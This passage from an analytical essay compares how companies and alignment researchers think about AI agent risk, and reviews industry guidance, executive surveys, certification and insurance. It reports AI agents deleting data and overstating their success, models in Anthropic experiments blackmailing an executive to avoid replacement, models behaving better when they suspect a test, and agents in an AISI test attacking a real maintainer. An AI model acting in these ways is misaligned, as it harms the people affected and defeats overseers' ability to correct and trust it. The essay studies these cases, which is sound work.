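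Replit or the developer of the agent's model could have investigated by replaying the session many times, changing one thing each time.

| Change or comparison | An ordinary mistake predicts | A wrong aim learned in training predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the documentation and a clear view of the database | Deletions and false claims mostly stop | They continue when they help it finish or look successful |
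| The agent must restate the freeze before each command | It remembers the rule and follows it | It restates the rule and breaks it |
| The agent has reason to think nobody will check | Little change | More violations |
| Someone sorts its false statements over many runs | They make its work look worse about as often as better | Most make its work look better |

No single row would be conclusive. For example, a model could describe its own work too favourably because its training text contains many cheerful progress reports. The rows together would still be informative, particularly if the same behaviour appeared in other products built on the same model. Removing the agent's permission to delete would be the best fix, but it would be the least informative experiment because the data would survive under either explanation.

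Neither SaaStr's article nor Masad's post reports such replays. The public evidence shows that access control failed and that the agent was unreliable, but it doesn't settle whether the agent was misaligned. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page is worded more carefully than OWASP's account. It says the agent "reportedly executed unauthorized destructive commands" and gives no motive.

### The same worry in other companies' words

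Google calls the problem "rogue actions", which *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) defines as anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. Prompt injection is a leading cause, but the term also covers an agent that misreads an ambiguous request and emails the wrong colleague. Because Google applies "rogue" to the action, whereas OWASP applies it to the agent, a company can use Google's term without a theory of the agent's goals. Google recommends that every agent have a human controller, limited powers and observable actions. Because Google trains models, it can also recommend training them to resist hostile instructions.

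Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, divided agent failures into security failures and safety failures in *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025). The safety failures include an agent putting its objective ahead of users' safety, and "organizational knowledge loss", in which a company hands over so much work to agents that its staff forget how to do it. The second is the gradual loss of control that Uuk and colleagues left out of their review.

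In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its request for information covered hostile inputs, tampered models, and models that harm security without an attacker, by exploiting loopholes in their instructions or pursuing misaligned objectives. The request treats misalignment as one more way a system can become insecure. It states alignment researchers' concern more clearly than anything in NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI, but it doesn't require companies to do anything.

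Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* the same month. Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make named people accountable, add technical controls and tell users what the agent can do. Most of the risks it describes are bad outcomes, such as mistaken or unauthorised actions, unfair decisions and leaked data. A company can recognise these without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

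These documents agree partly because the same people worked on them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's list draws on OWASP's earlier work on agent threats, and OWASP's review board included two leaders of Microsoft's red team and a NIST researcher. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an industry consensus than it looks, but it helps companies that have to satisfy several of these documents at once.

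Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. The comparison is useful because companies already have controls for insiders. For example, a payroll clerk cannot both create an employee and approve that employee's first payment, and a firm could apply the same rule to an agent now.

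Security teams usually also worry about a third kind of insider, one who wants something the employer does not. This kind is the closest to misalignment, but Nadella's description, as reported, leaves it out. The comparison with insiders is also limited because a dishonest clerk works for one firm, while thousands of firms may run the same model, and any harmful behavior it learned in training would be present in all of them.

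Microsoft's advice to customers is about what an agent may access. For the models it trains itself, Microsoft has also drafted rules on how a model should behave when it can access something it shouldn't touch, which only the company that trains the model can influence. The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

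### Permissions, logs and a kill switch

Like OWASP's earlier advice on excessive agency, most of this guidance applies whatever the cause of an agent's behaviour. Velida's own project, an assistant that answers questions about personal health data, has 12 tools, all read-only, so even a misaligned model could not delete a record. Velida can also disable the agent's identity without shutting down the rest of the service. The project still lacks tamper-proof logs and automatic alerts, so somebody would have to notice a problem before disabling the agent.

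Velida also works through a hypothetical incident in which the assistant starts using all 12 tools for every message, even a greeting, after the provider updates the model. Velida disables the assistant, rewrites its instructions, locks the model version so that it can't change unannounced, tests the result and switches the assistant back on. These steps protect the users, but they don't include asking why the update changed the model's behaviour or telling the provider that it did.

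Security companies do use language that suggests an interest in why agents misbehave. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson for developers, says that existing controls check what an agent may do but not "why it is doing it". Its example is a fictional agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's search index. Indexer reads an ordinary-looking memo that praises popular content, and gradually moves security warnings down the search results because few people open them. Every action is within its permissions, and investigators find no broken rule.

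Snyk's main remedy is a machine-readable statement of what the agent should read, do and produce. Software enforces it while the agent runs. Snyk admits that this is an emerging practice, not a mature standard. Even a perfect version would only compare Indexer's behaviour with its job description. "Why" here means whether the agent is still doing its assigned job, whereas an alignment researcher would want to know what in the model's training made it so easy to divert.

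Snyk's real-world parallel is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty update left old code running on one server. That software had no aims and had learned nothing, which makes the difference plainer. The comparison is still fair for a security team, because the team would respond the same way in both cases, by noticing the problem quickly and stopping the system.

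The payroll agent that closes queries without answering them shows the limits of this approach. The agent needs permission to close queries, so the firm cannot remove that permission. The log records 400 closures in a morning, which looks productive. The kill switch works, but nobody has a reason to press it until the cashiers complain. Monitoring would help only if somebody had thought to count how many people asked the same question again.

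Once the firm has caught the agent closing queries unanswered, it can learn something about the cause without access to the model's training. It could stop scoring the agent on open queries and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the firm had set a bad target and can set a better one. If it continues, the firm could give the same backlog to another supplier's model. A large difference between the two would suggest that the first model already had this tendency before the firm deployed it, which would give the firm something specific to report. OWASP's seven measures include neither test.

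Sotiropoulos does mention a cause in training. One of his slides, headed "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie", cites OpenAI research linking hallucination to the pressure on models to supply an answer. But his recommendations are again about inputs, permissions, credentials and logs, and they leave out the information that would help the model's developer.

### Blackmail in a fictional firm

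Anthropic compared language models to insiders before security companies did. In June 2025, a month before Lemkin lost his database, it published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle described the models as possible "insider threats". The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as agents with access to email. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair.

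When the agent also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. Instructions written in capital letters had similarly failed to stop Replit's agent.

The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. Unlike the Replit case, the experiments could be repeated under changed conditions, so the researchers could remove the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals and see what each contributed. They also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5%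 of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. A company that tests an agent before launch might therefore see better behaviour than its customers will.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that training can change this kind of behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct in one set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved test scores, but not results in separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". So a supplier's good score on a published scenario may show only that its model has learned that scenario, and a payroll firm cannot tell from outside whether this is the case.

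### A model too good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier ones, with a marked improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

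For an ordinary company, this was a familiar kind of warning that attackers would soon have better tools and that it should fix its software faster. The restriction was about what people might do with the model. The company could act on the warning without considering what such a model might do without being told to attack anyone.

### The open-source maintainer

That question came up three months later, on 28 July 2026, when the institute discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run a single hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6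 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute knew of no real-world harm but called the matter "a serious security incident" in a statement that the law firm Pinsent Masons relayed to its business readers. The test allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. IT Brief UK reports that the models had not escaped the institute's research environment.

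The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the phrase "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She compared the behaviour with the shortcuts that AI systems have long found, which meet the stated goal but violate the designers' intent. She has a good argument against the idea that the agent had plans of its own. But Uuk and colleagues count a system as misaligned if it pursues its goal in ways its designers did not intend, so her comparison is compatible with calling the agent misaligned.

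The institute then replayed the scenario, which nobody reported doing with Replit's agent. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a misunderstanding explains its behaviour poorly. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be an effect of the test.

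Anthropic assessed the incident in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had earlier examined four other cases in which Claude reached real systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic, the testers in those cases had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated makes a different kind of mistake from one that attacks a person it knows is real, though a victim's logs might look the same in both cases.

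The guidance for companies covers the agents they run themselves, and the maintainer was not running any. As far as anyone has said, neither was the fitness business in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). An Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book a class that was sold out, which led to what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. A company attacked by such an agent cannot limit the agent's permissions, read its logs or shut it down, because someone else runs it. The company can repair the flaw that let the agent in, as it would after any intrusion, but it may never learn whether a person had asked for the attack.

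## 2026: what surveys of executives measure and leave out

In 2026, firms that sell AI, AI advice or AI audits repeatedly surveyed executives about whether their companies had the technology under control. The surveys cover thousands of companies and show what senior managers recognise as an AI problem. They show little about misalignment because the firms hardly asked about it.

### What counts as an incident

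IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. IBM's examples were an agent failure, a data exposure, a wrong decision driven by AI and a security breach. Among those reporting such an incident, 40% (about a third of everyone surveyed) said their organisation had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response.

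That may not be negligent, because a company has no need to rewrite a sensible rule that an employee broke. The 80% also includes incidents of very different seriousness. The payroll firm would count if its chatbot showed one customer another's records and the head of operations told the directors that afternoon, and so would a firm whose agent had emptied a bank account. A company whose staff report problems promptly may look worse than one whose staff keep quiet.

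The accounting and consulting firm EY published both a much lower figure and a higher one. In September EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives in the United States, and named the growing risks as reputational damage, cybersecurity and "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. According to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), the 202 respondents came from public companies worth more than a billion dollars, and 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects. Less than three months later, EY published *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), based on a survey run with Oxford Economics. This time EY also counted near misses, and 99% of organisations reported at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention.

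Three more surveys used other definitions. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) covers a March poll of technology executives. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the market-research firm Vanson Bourne. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the technology news outlet VentureBeat of 140 of its readers and panel members.

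| Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Large US public companies (EY, September) | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Technology executives (EY, March) | A confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past 12 months | 45% |
| Companies that had introduced or expanded AI quickly (Vanson Bourne) | Security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems | 46% |
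| Companies that test AI before release (VentureBeat, August) | An agent or feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers | 61% |
| Executives in Europe and the Middle East (IBM) | An AI-related incident that reached the board or top management | 80% |
| Business and government leaders (EY, December) | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention | 99% |

The surveys differ in both their respondents and their definitions, so nobody can say how much of the gap between 36% and 99% comes from each. But the definitions clearly matter. Air Canada's false answer about bereavement fares counts as a failure in front of a customer, but hardly as a material loss, since the airline had to pay only $650.88 in damages.

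EY's list of risks was different a year earlier. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* reports that the most common causes of losses in EY's 2025 survey were breaches of AI regulations (57%), sustainability setbacks (55%) and biased outputs (53%). By September 2026 EY was emphasising cybersecurity and unapproved tools. The surveys had different respondents, so the difference may reflect a change in EY's questions more than a change in companies' losses. In the 2025 survey, only 12% of executives could match the right controls to five AI risks, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their judgement of how well their own controls work.

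### Policies on paper

Almost every company in EY's September survey (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports EY's finding that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The true share could be higher, since executives can only report the shortcuts they know about. Ethics workers had described this decoupling of policy from practice in interviews three years earlier.

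IBM asked about a similar situation in milder terms. Asked what their company did when it wanted to deploy AI before its governance was ready, 56% of executives said it went ahead "within agreed risk limits" while governance was being completed, and 33% said it waited. Some of the 56% might have admitted to "bypassing" governance if IBM had used EY's word, although others may have set real limits and kept to them.

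The contrast was even sharper on questions about boards. In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders between 13 February and 18 March and found that 48% of boards had set no expectations for AI governance, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a board can make a director responsible for AI risk without telling that director what it expects.

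None of this describes the payroll firm well. With 60 employees, it was too small for EY's September survey, and Vanson Bourne included only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Strand Partners surveyed European businesses for Amazon Web Services (AWS), including small and medium-sized companies, and found that only 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI (Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). A documented approach is not quite the same as a formal policy, and the countries differ, but the gap between 98% and 24% is a reason not to treat billion-dollar companies as typical.

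In Vanson Bourne's sample, 90% of companies with revenue of up to $5 billion wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of larger ones. However, it is easy for respondents to agree that they want better control. A Canadian healthcare manager's comment is more revealing, and shows that the problem Samsung had in 2023 persisted. The manager uploaded company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, and thought that blocking access did not work.

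### Did trust in agents collapse in a month?

In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they already let some changes go into live software based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year. The survey made news because the figure had fallen from 75% in July.

The 56% combines what companies do with what they plan. Of all 140 August respondents, 27% already allowed such changes, but only for low-risk agents or changes. Another 20% were working towards it, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% used no autonomous agents and 2% were unsure. VentureBeat leaves out the 16% without agents when it calculates the 56%, which is therefore a share of about 118 respondents.

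A sample of that size can still detect a large change. If July's sample was about as big and both were random, a 19-point fall would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the true fall would probably be between about 7 and 31 points. A different mix of job titles can't explain the fall either. People with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. They were more permissive than average in July, at 88%, so their larger share should have raised August's overall figure, but their own figure fell to 61%.

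But VentureBeat surveyed separate groups in the two months, and neither sample was random, because respondents chose to take part. Plumb acknowledges this but still calls the result a meaningful shift "within the surveyed organizations". Because the groups were separate, the results don't show that any organisation shifted. August's readers may have worked in more cautious industries.

Other results from the same series suggest that the samples vary a great deal. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, which is remarkably fast for new testing software. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reported that the share of organisations fully trusting automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, while the rate at which approved agents later failed customers stayed the same.

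The figure had also risen before it fell. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reported that 66% of respondents in an earlier wave allowed or were preparing for unreviewed changes, and advised readers to treat the findings as "directional, not precise". If that 66% included companies without agents, it should be compared with August's 47%. A rise and fall of this size within one summer cannot support a headline about enterprises losing trust in agents. VentureBeat would have better evidence if it surveyed the same companies repeatedly over several months.

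The wording of a question can change survey answers more than they changed in any month. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, found that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live software on their own "under specific conditions", according to RCPmag (2026). Only 2% said that no amount of safeguards would be enough. The 98% could include leaders who would insist on a month of testing and a person watching every step.

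### The questions closest to loss of control

A survey by the analyst firm EMA came nearest to the concerns of alignment researchers. It found that 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act beyond their intended scope, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). The question is useful because a manager can answer it without a theory of the agent's goals. For the same reason, the 65% figure does not measure misalignment. An agent may leave its scope because someone gave it the wrong permissions, wrote a vague instruction or planted a hostile one. The question also misses misbehavior within an agent's scope, such as that of the payroll agent that closed queries without answering them, since closing queries was its job.

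In Vanson Bourne's survey, 25% of companies that had introduced or expanded AI quickly reported losing "visibility, control or agent permissions". That description would fit a manager who can't list the accounts an agent uses as well as one whose agent keeps running after an order to stop. The survey also defined autonomy loosely. It counted robotic process automation, which usually means scripts that copy data from one program to another, so even a script written in 2015 could qualify. Among respondents, 56% said their robotic process automation could act without routine review or approval.

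IBM asked executives what they would need by 2027 to manage agents that make decisions without approval at each step. In response, 29% chose the ability to halt agents immediately across the company, and 33% chose legal or contractual terms on suppliers' liability. Some may have left out a halt mechanism because they already had one, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that executives consider liability terms more important.

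EY's March poll used the broadest definition of the surveys, apparently by accident. It described autonomous AI as systems that can "understand, learn and perform any intellectual task" at least as well as people, which is close to common definitions of artificial general intelligence. Much of the worry about losing control of AI is about such systems. But EY's findings were about unapproved projects, leaked data and speed to market, and executives who said they were adopting autonomous AI probably had ordinary agents in mind.

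VentureBeat's survey included safety as a category of spending on reliability. When respondents chose the category that would grow most, 11% picked safety and policy evaluation, compared with 30% for human review. Plumb explains that such evaluation checks whether an agent refuses when it should, follows policy and avoids harmful output. These checks apply the chatbot-era meaning of safety to agents.

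AWS's advice came closer to addressing misalignment than any sponsor's headline survey question did. For its report *Reimagine 2026*, AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations, and the technical risks it identified included security, privacy and data leakage. But it also recommended setting security limits outside the agent, because agents can "misinterpret or work around embedded rules". An alignment researcher would want to investigate an agent that worked around a rule rather than misinterpreting it by mistake, and a survey could ask executives whether they had seen this happen. OWASP's list for agents, available since December 2025, includes an entry on rogue agents and offers suitable examples for such a question.

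### What the sponsors sell

IBM sells AI software and consulting, including tools for governing AI. EY sells audits, risk advice and cybersecurity services. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the September survey on EY's assurance pages, and McLain is a leader of the practice's AI work. According to Neely, 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. The figure is believable, since a careful reviewer nearly always finds something, but it is also convenient for a firm that carries out such reviews.

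EY's December headline linking AI controls to savings has a similar weakness, because a well-managed company may have both without either causing the other. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report larger savings. Only 6% of the 1,754 respondents had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", which is the ability to monitor most or all of a company's agents, detect problems and recover from them. Yet 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions.

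Retelling can make a sponsored survey's result sound more alarming than the sponsor did. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reported Grant Thornton's finding that 78% of leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. The title of Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026) presents that lack of full confidence as failure, although the 78% would include an executive who was 90% sure of passing.

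Survey sponsors that sell audits benefit when companies feel exposed to risk, but sponsors that sell agents want companies to feel almost ready to use them. In July 2025, the automation company Workato and AWS sponsored a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders. It found that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, according to Fortune (2025). This result is more credible because it is unfavorable to companies that sell automation, although a supplier can also use distrust to advertise a safer product. IBM's finding that a third of executives want contracts making suppliers liable for agent failures deserves some trust for the same reason, since IBM is a supplier.

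Readers also sometimes can't tell who paid for a survey. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, alongside the Vanson Bourne results but does not name the survey's sponsor.

Government statisticians can study ordinary companies better because they have no audits or agents to sell and can draw a random sample from a register of businesses, which gives a 60-person payroll firm a known chance of selection. But counting the companies that use AI would not show what those companies mean by safety. Statisticians would have to ask what had gone wrong, using questions that distinguish between a leak, a wrong answer and an agent that ignored an instruction.

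### What 272 experts were asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries, asking very different questions from those in the surveys of executives. Saeri, of MIT and the University of Queensland, had also led the catalogue of 831 safety measures. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the data or the analysis.

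The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasoning in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw the whole group's ratings and reasoning and could revise their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163.

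For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The researchers then averaged the points. Suppose three experts put 2, 5 and 44 points on catastrophe. The average is 17%, although none of them gave that estimate and two gave far lower ones. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in the study disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment.

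Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. The thresholds for deaths and losses are far higher than those in California's SB 53, so the same word covers very different events.

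The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, and misalignment was about 17%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for misalignment fell to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10% even with those precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. These chances cannot be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

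The panel's estimates of AI risk were probably skewed upwards. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but under far stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

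### Why the answers do not compare

IBM's 80% comes from executives looking back over one year at one organisation, while the experts considered 18 risks to the whole world over the next five years. Comparing the two therefore can't show that executives worry about leaks while specialists worry about catastrophe. Four in five boards could hear about a leaked file or a broken agent every year whether the chance of a global catastrophe was 0.1% or 20%. An executive who reported no incidents might also privately agree with all the experts' estimates.

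One of the panel's questions could be put to executives almost unchanged. The experts chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years, without estimating probabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, so the experts shared no common list either. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth, although the experts had ranked it only 20th for severity. Executives would recognise that worry, since 45% in Vanson Bourne's survey believed their staff used AI output without checking it.

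TechTarget, a publisher for technology buyers, sees the study as a sign that AI governance focuses on risks that fit existing security work. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the study and co-founded the AI governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that a model could be perfectly secure and still be the wrong tool for choosing whom to hire from a set of CVs. For example, the payroll firm's biased hiring tool could pass a security review.

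The experts held the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, mainly responsible for most of the risks, which might reassure an executive who leaves misalignment to the supplier. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies further down the supply chain would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. But the experts gave those companies moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Few companies seem to check their suppliers closely. In IBM's survey, 21% of executives said their organisation continuously monitored the risks of other companies' AI, and 13% said it required independent assurance or certification.

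## How safety norms reach companies, and what the difference in meaning does to them

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a company must do before or while it uses AI. Even a company that asks little of its AI suppliers and employs no one who studies AI safety can adopt such a norm, because it may have to satisfy its customers, its insurer and the developer whose model it rents.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) explains why organisations in the same field become alike. Companies give in to pressure from governments and other organisations they depend on. When they don't know what works, they copy companies that seem successful. They also hire professionals who learned the same methods and take them from job to job. None of this requires evidence that the methods work. Imitation should be common in AI safety because, as one developer complained to Gao and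 colleagues, nobody has a measure of whether a model is safe enough.

### What customers ask

Large buyers of software often send a supplier a security questionnaire before they sign a contract. If a supermarket chain sends one to a payroll firm, the firm has to answer or lose the sale, even though no law requires an answer.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, publishes *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, which gives audit steps for companies that buy AI services. In one group of steps, the auditor confirms that contracts state audit requirements for vendors, that the company's policy states which duties belong to the cloud provider, and that someone regularly checks where AI data is stored. The auditor also examines how the company monitors its employees' use of AI tools and whether past reviews changed anything.

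A supermarket that turned these steps into questions for its payroll firm would learn where its salary records are and who must protect them. The firm could answer every question truthfully and never consider whether its agent closes queries without answering them. The steps follow cloud security practice, where the usual worries are intruders and data leaks.

### A certificate that buyers can look up

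The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 "trustmark" on its STAR registry, a public list that buyers use to check suppliers' security. BSI, the British standards body, sells one of the audits a company needs for the certificate.

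Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires outsiders to test the agent itself. According to the version of the controls published by LatticeFlow, qualified third parties must test at least every three months for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception. Frequent testing is valuable to a company that rents a model from a provider, because the provider may update the model between annual audits.

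Deception is also close to what alignment researchers worry about, but here it is listed as one kind of bad output, alongside angry replies. A tester might catch the payroll chatbot falsely confirming that a customer had submitted the month's payroll, but would not have to find out whether the model had learned to please people, a tendency that would affect answers nobody tested.

The Cloud Security Alliance summarises the safety part of AIUC-1 as testing, monitoring and human review of harmful outputs. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, also lists "protecting brand reputation" as a purpose. A company that learned about safety from this guide could reasonably conclude that an embarrassing chatbot is unsafe and that a misaligned one is safe if it is polite.

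### What insurers leave out

Insurers could reward companies for taking precautions, but in 2026 many were preparing to stop covering AI. In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, began offering three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to its parent company, Verisk, the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

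If the payroll firm's insurer used that exclusion, the firm's general liability policy might no longer pay for the cashier's reopened wound. The exclusion depends only on whether the injury is connected to generative AI, so it would not matter whether the model lacked the rule on sick pay or had learned to sound confident. An insurer that relies on the exclusion has little reason to ask about the cause or to teach the firm anything.

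Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed by April to use these exclusions or their own equivalents. A review found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year. The records are filings with state regulators, not policies, so they do not support the headline. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that it might be impossible to know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

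The market has not settled on an alternative. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described insurers as split, with no clear standard. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy covering small and medium-sized companies' liability for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A firm with 60 employees could buy a policy like that, and the application form might be the first document where the firm has to say how it controls its agents.

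AIUC hopes that insurance will spread better practice. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. But insurers know how much airbags help from many years of crashes, and they have no comparable record for certified agents. AIUC also profits from both the certificate and the insurance.

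### Terms and defaults set by the model provider

A company that rents a model also has to accept the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed CV screening and hiring tools among high-risk uses. A qualified person had to review the output before a decision became final, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI. Anthropic's 2025 revision limited these requirements to products whose output goes to consumers. The payroll firm sells its hiring tool to a supermarket, where a recruiter sees the rankings, so the requirements that would have covered the tool in 2024 may no longer apply.

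Default settings reach even companies that never read the policy. In 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on text sent through its API, which reduced a privacy risk for all API customers at once. A default is probably the quickest way to spread a norm, but companies learn very little from it because nobody there has to notice it.

Both examples concern what happens to data or how a customer uses a model. Neither would prompt the payroll firm to report strange model behavior to the developer.

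### What vendors and consultants teach

Vendors publish guides to AI safety to attract customers. These guides are poor authorities on the subject, but they are good evidence of what companies hear about it. Netrix Global, an IT services company, tells managers that AI safety "equals controls you can audit, not intentions you can point to". Its guide also calls alignment a practical requirement for any organisation that runs AI and names reward hacking as a safety problem.

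None of this appears in the guide's pre-launch checklist. Its eight items cover named owners, a register of AI uses, data protection, access rights, prompt injection, output filters, monitoring and an incident plan. These are useful, and also much closer to the services Netrix Global sells. A consultant would find it harder to sell a misalignment test to a company that cannot retrain its model.

The software vendor Rework gives a fuller definition in *What is AI Safety?*, covering systems that behave differently when people are watching and systems that acquire resources their task doesn't need. It then advises that most businesses need only the practical engineering side for now, such as testing for failures, limiting what agents can do and keeping people involved in important decisions.

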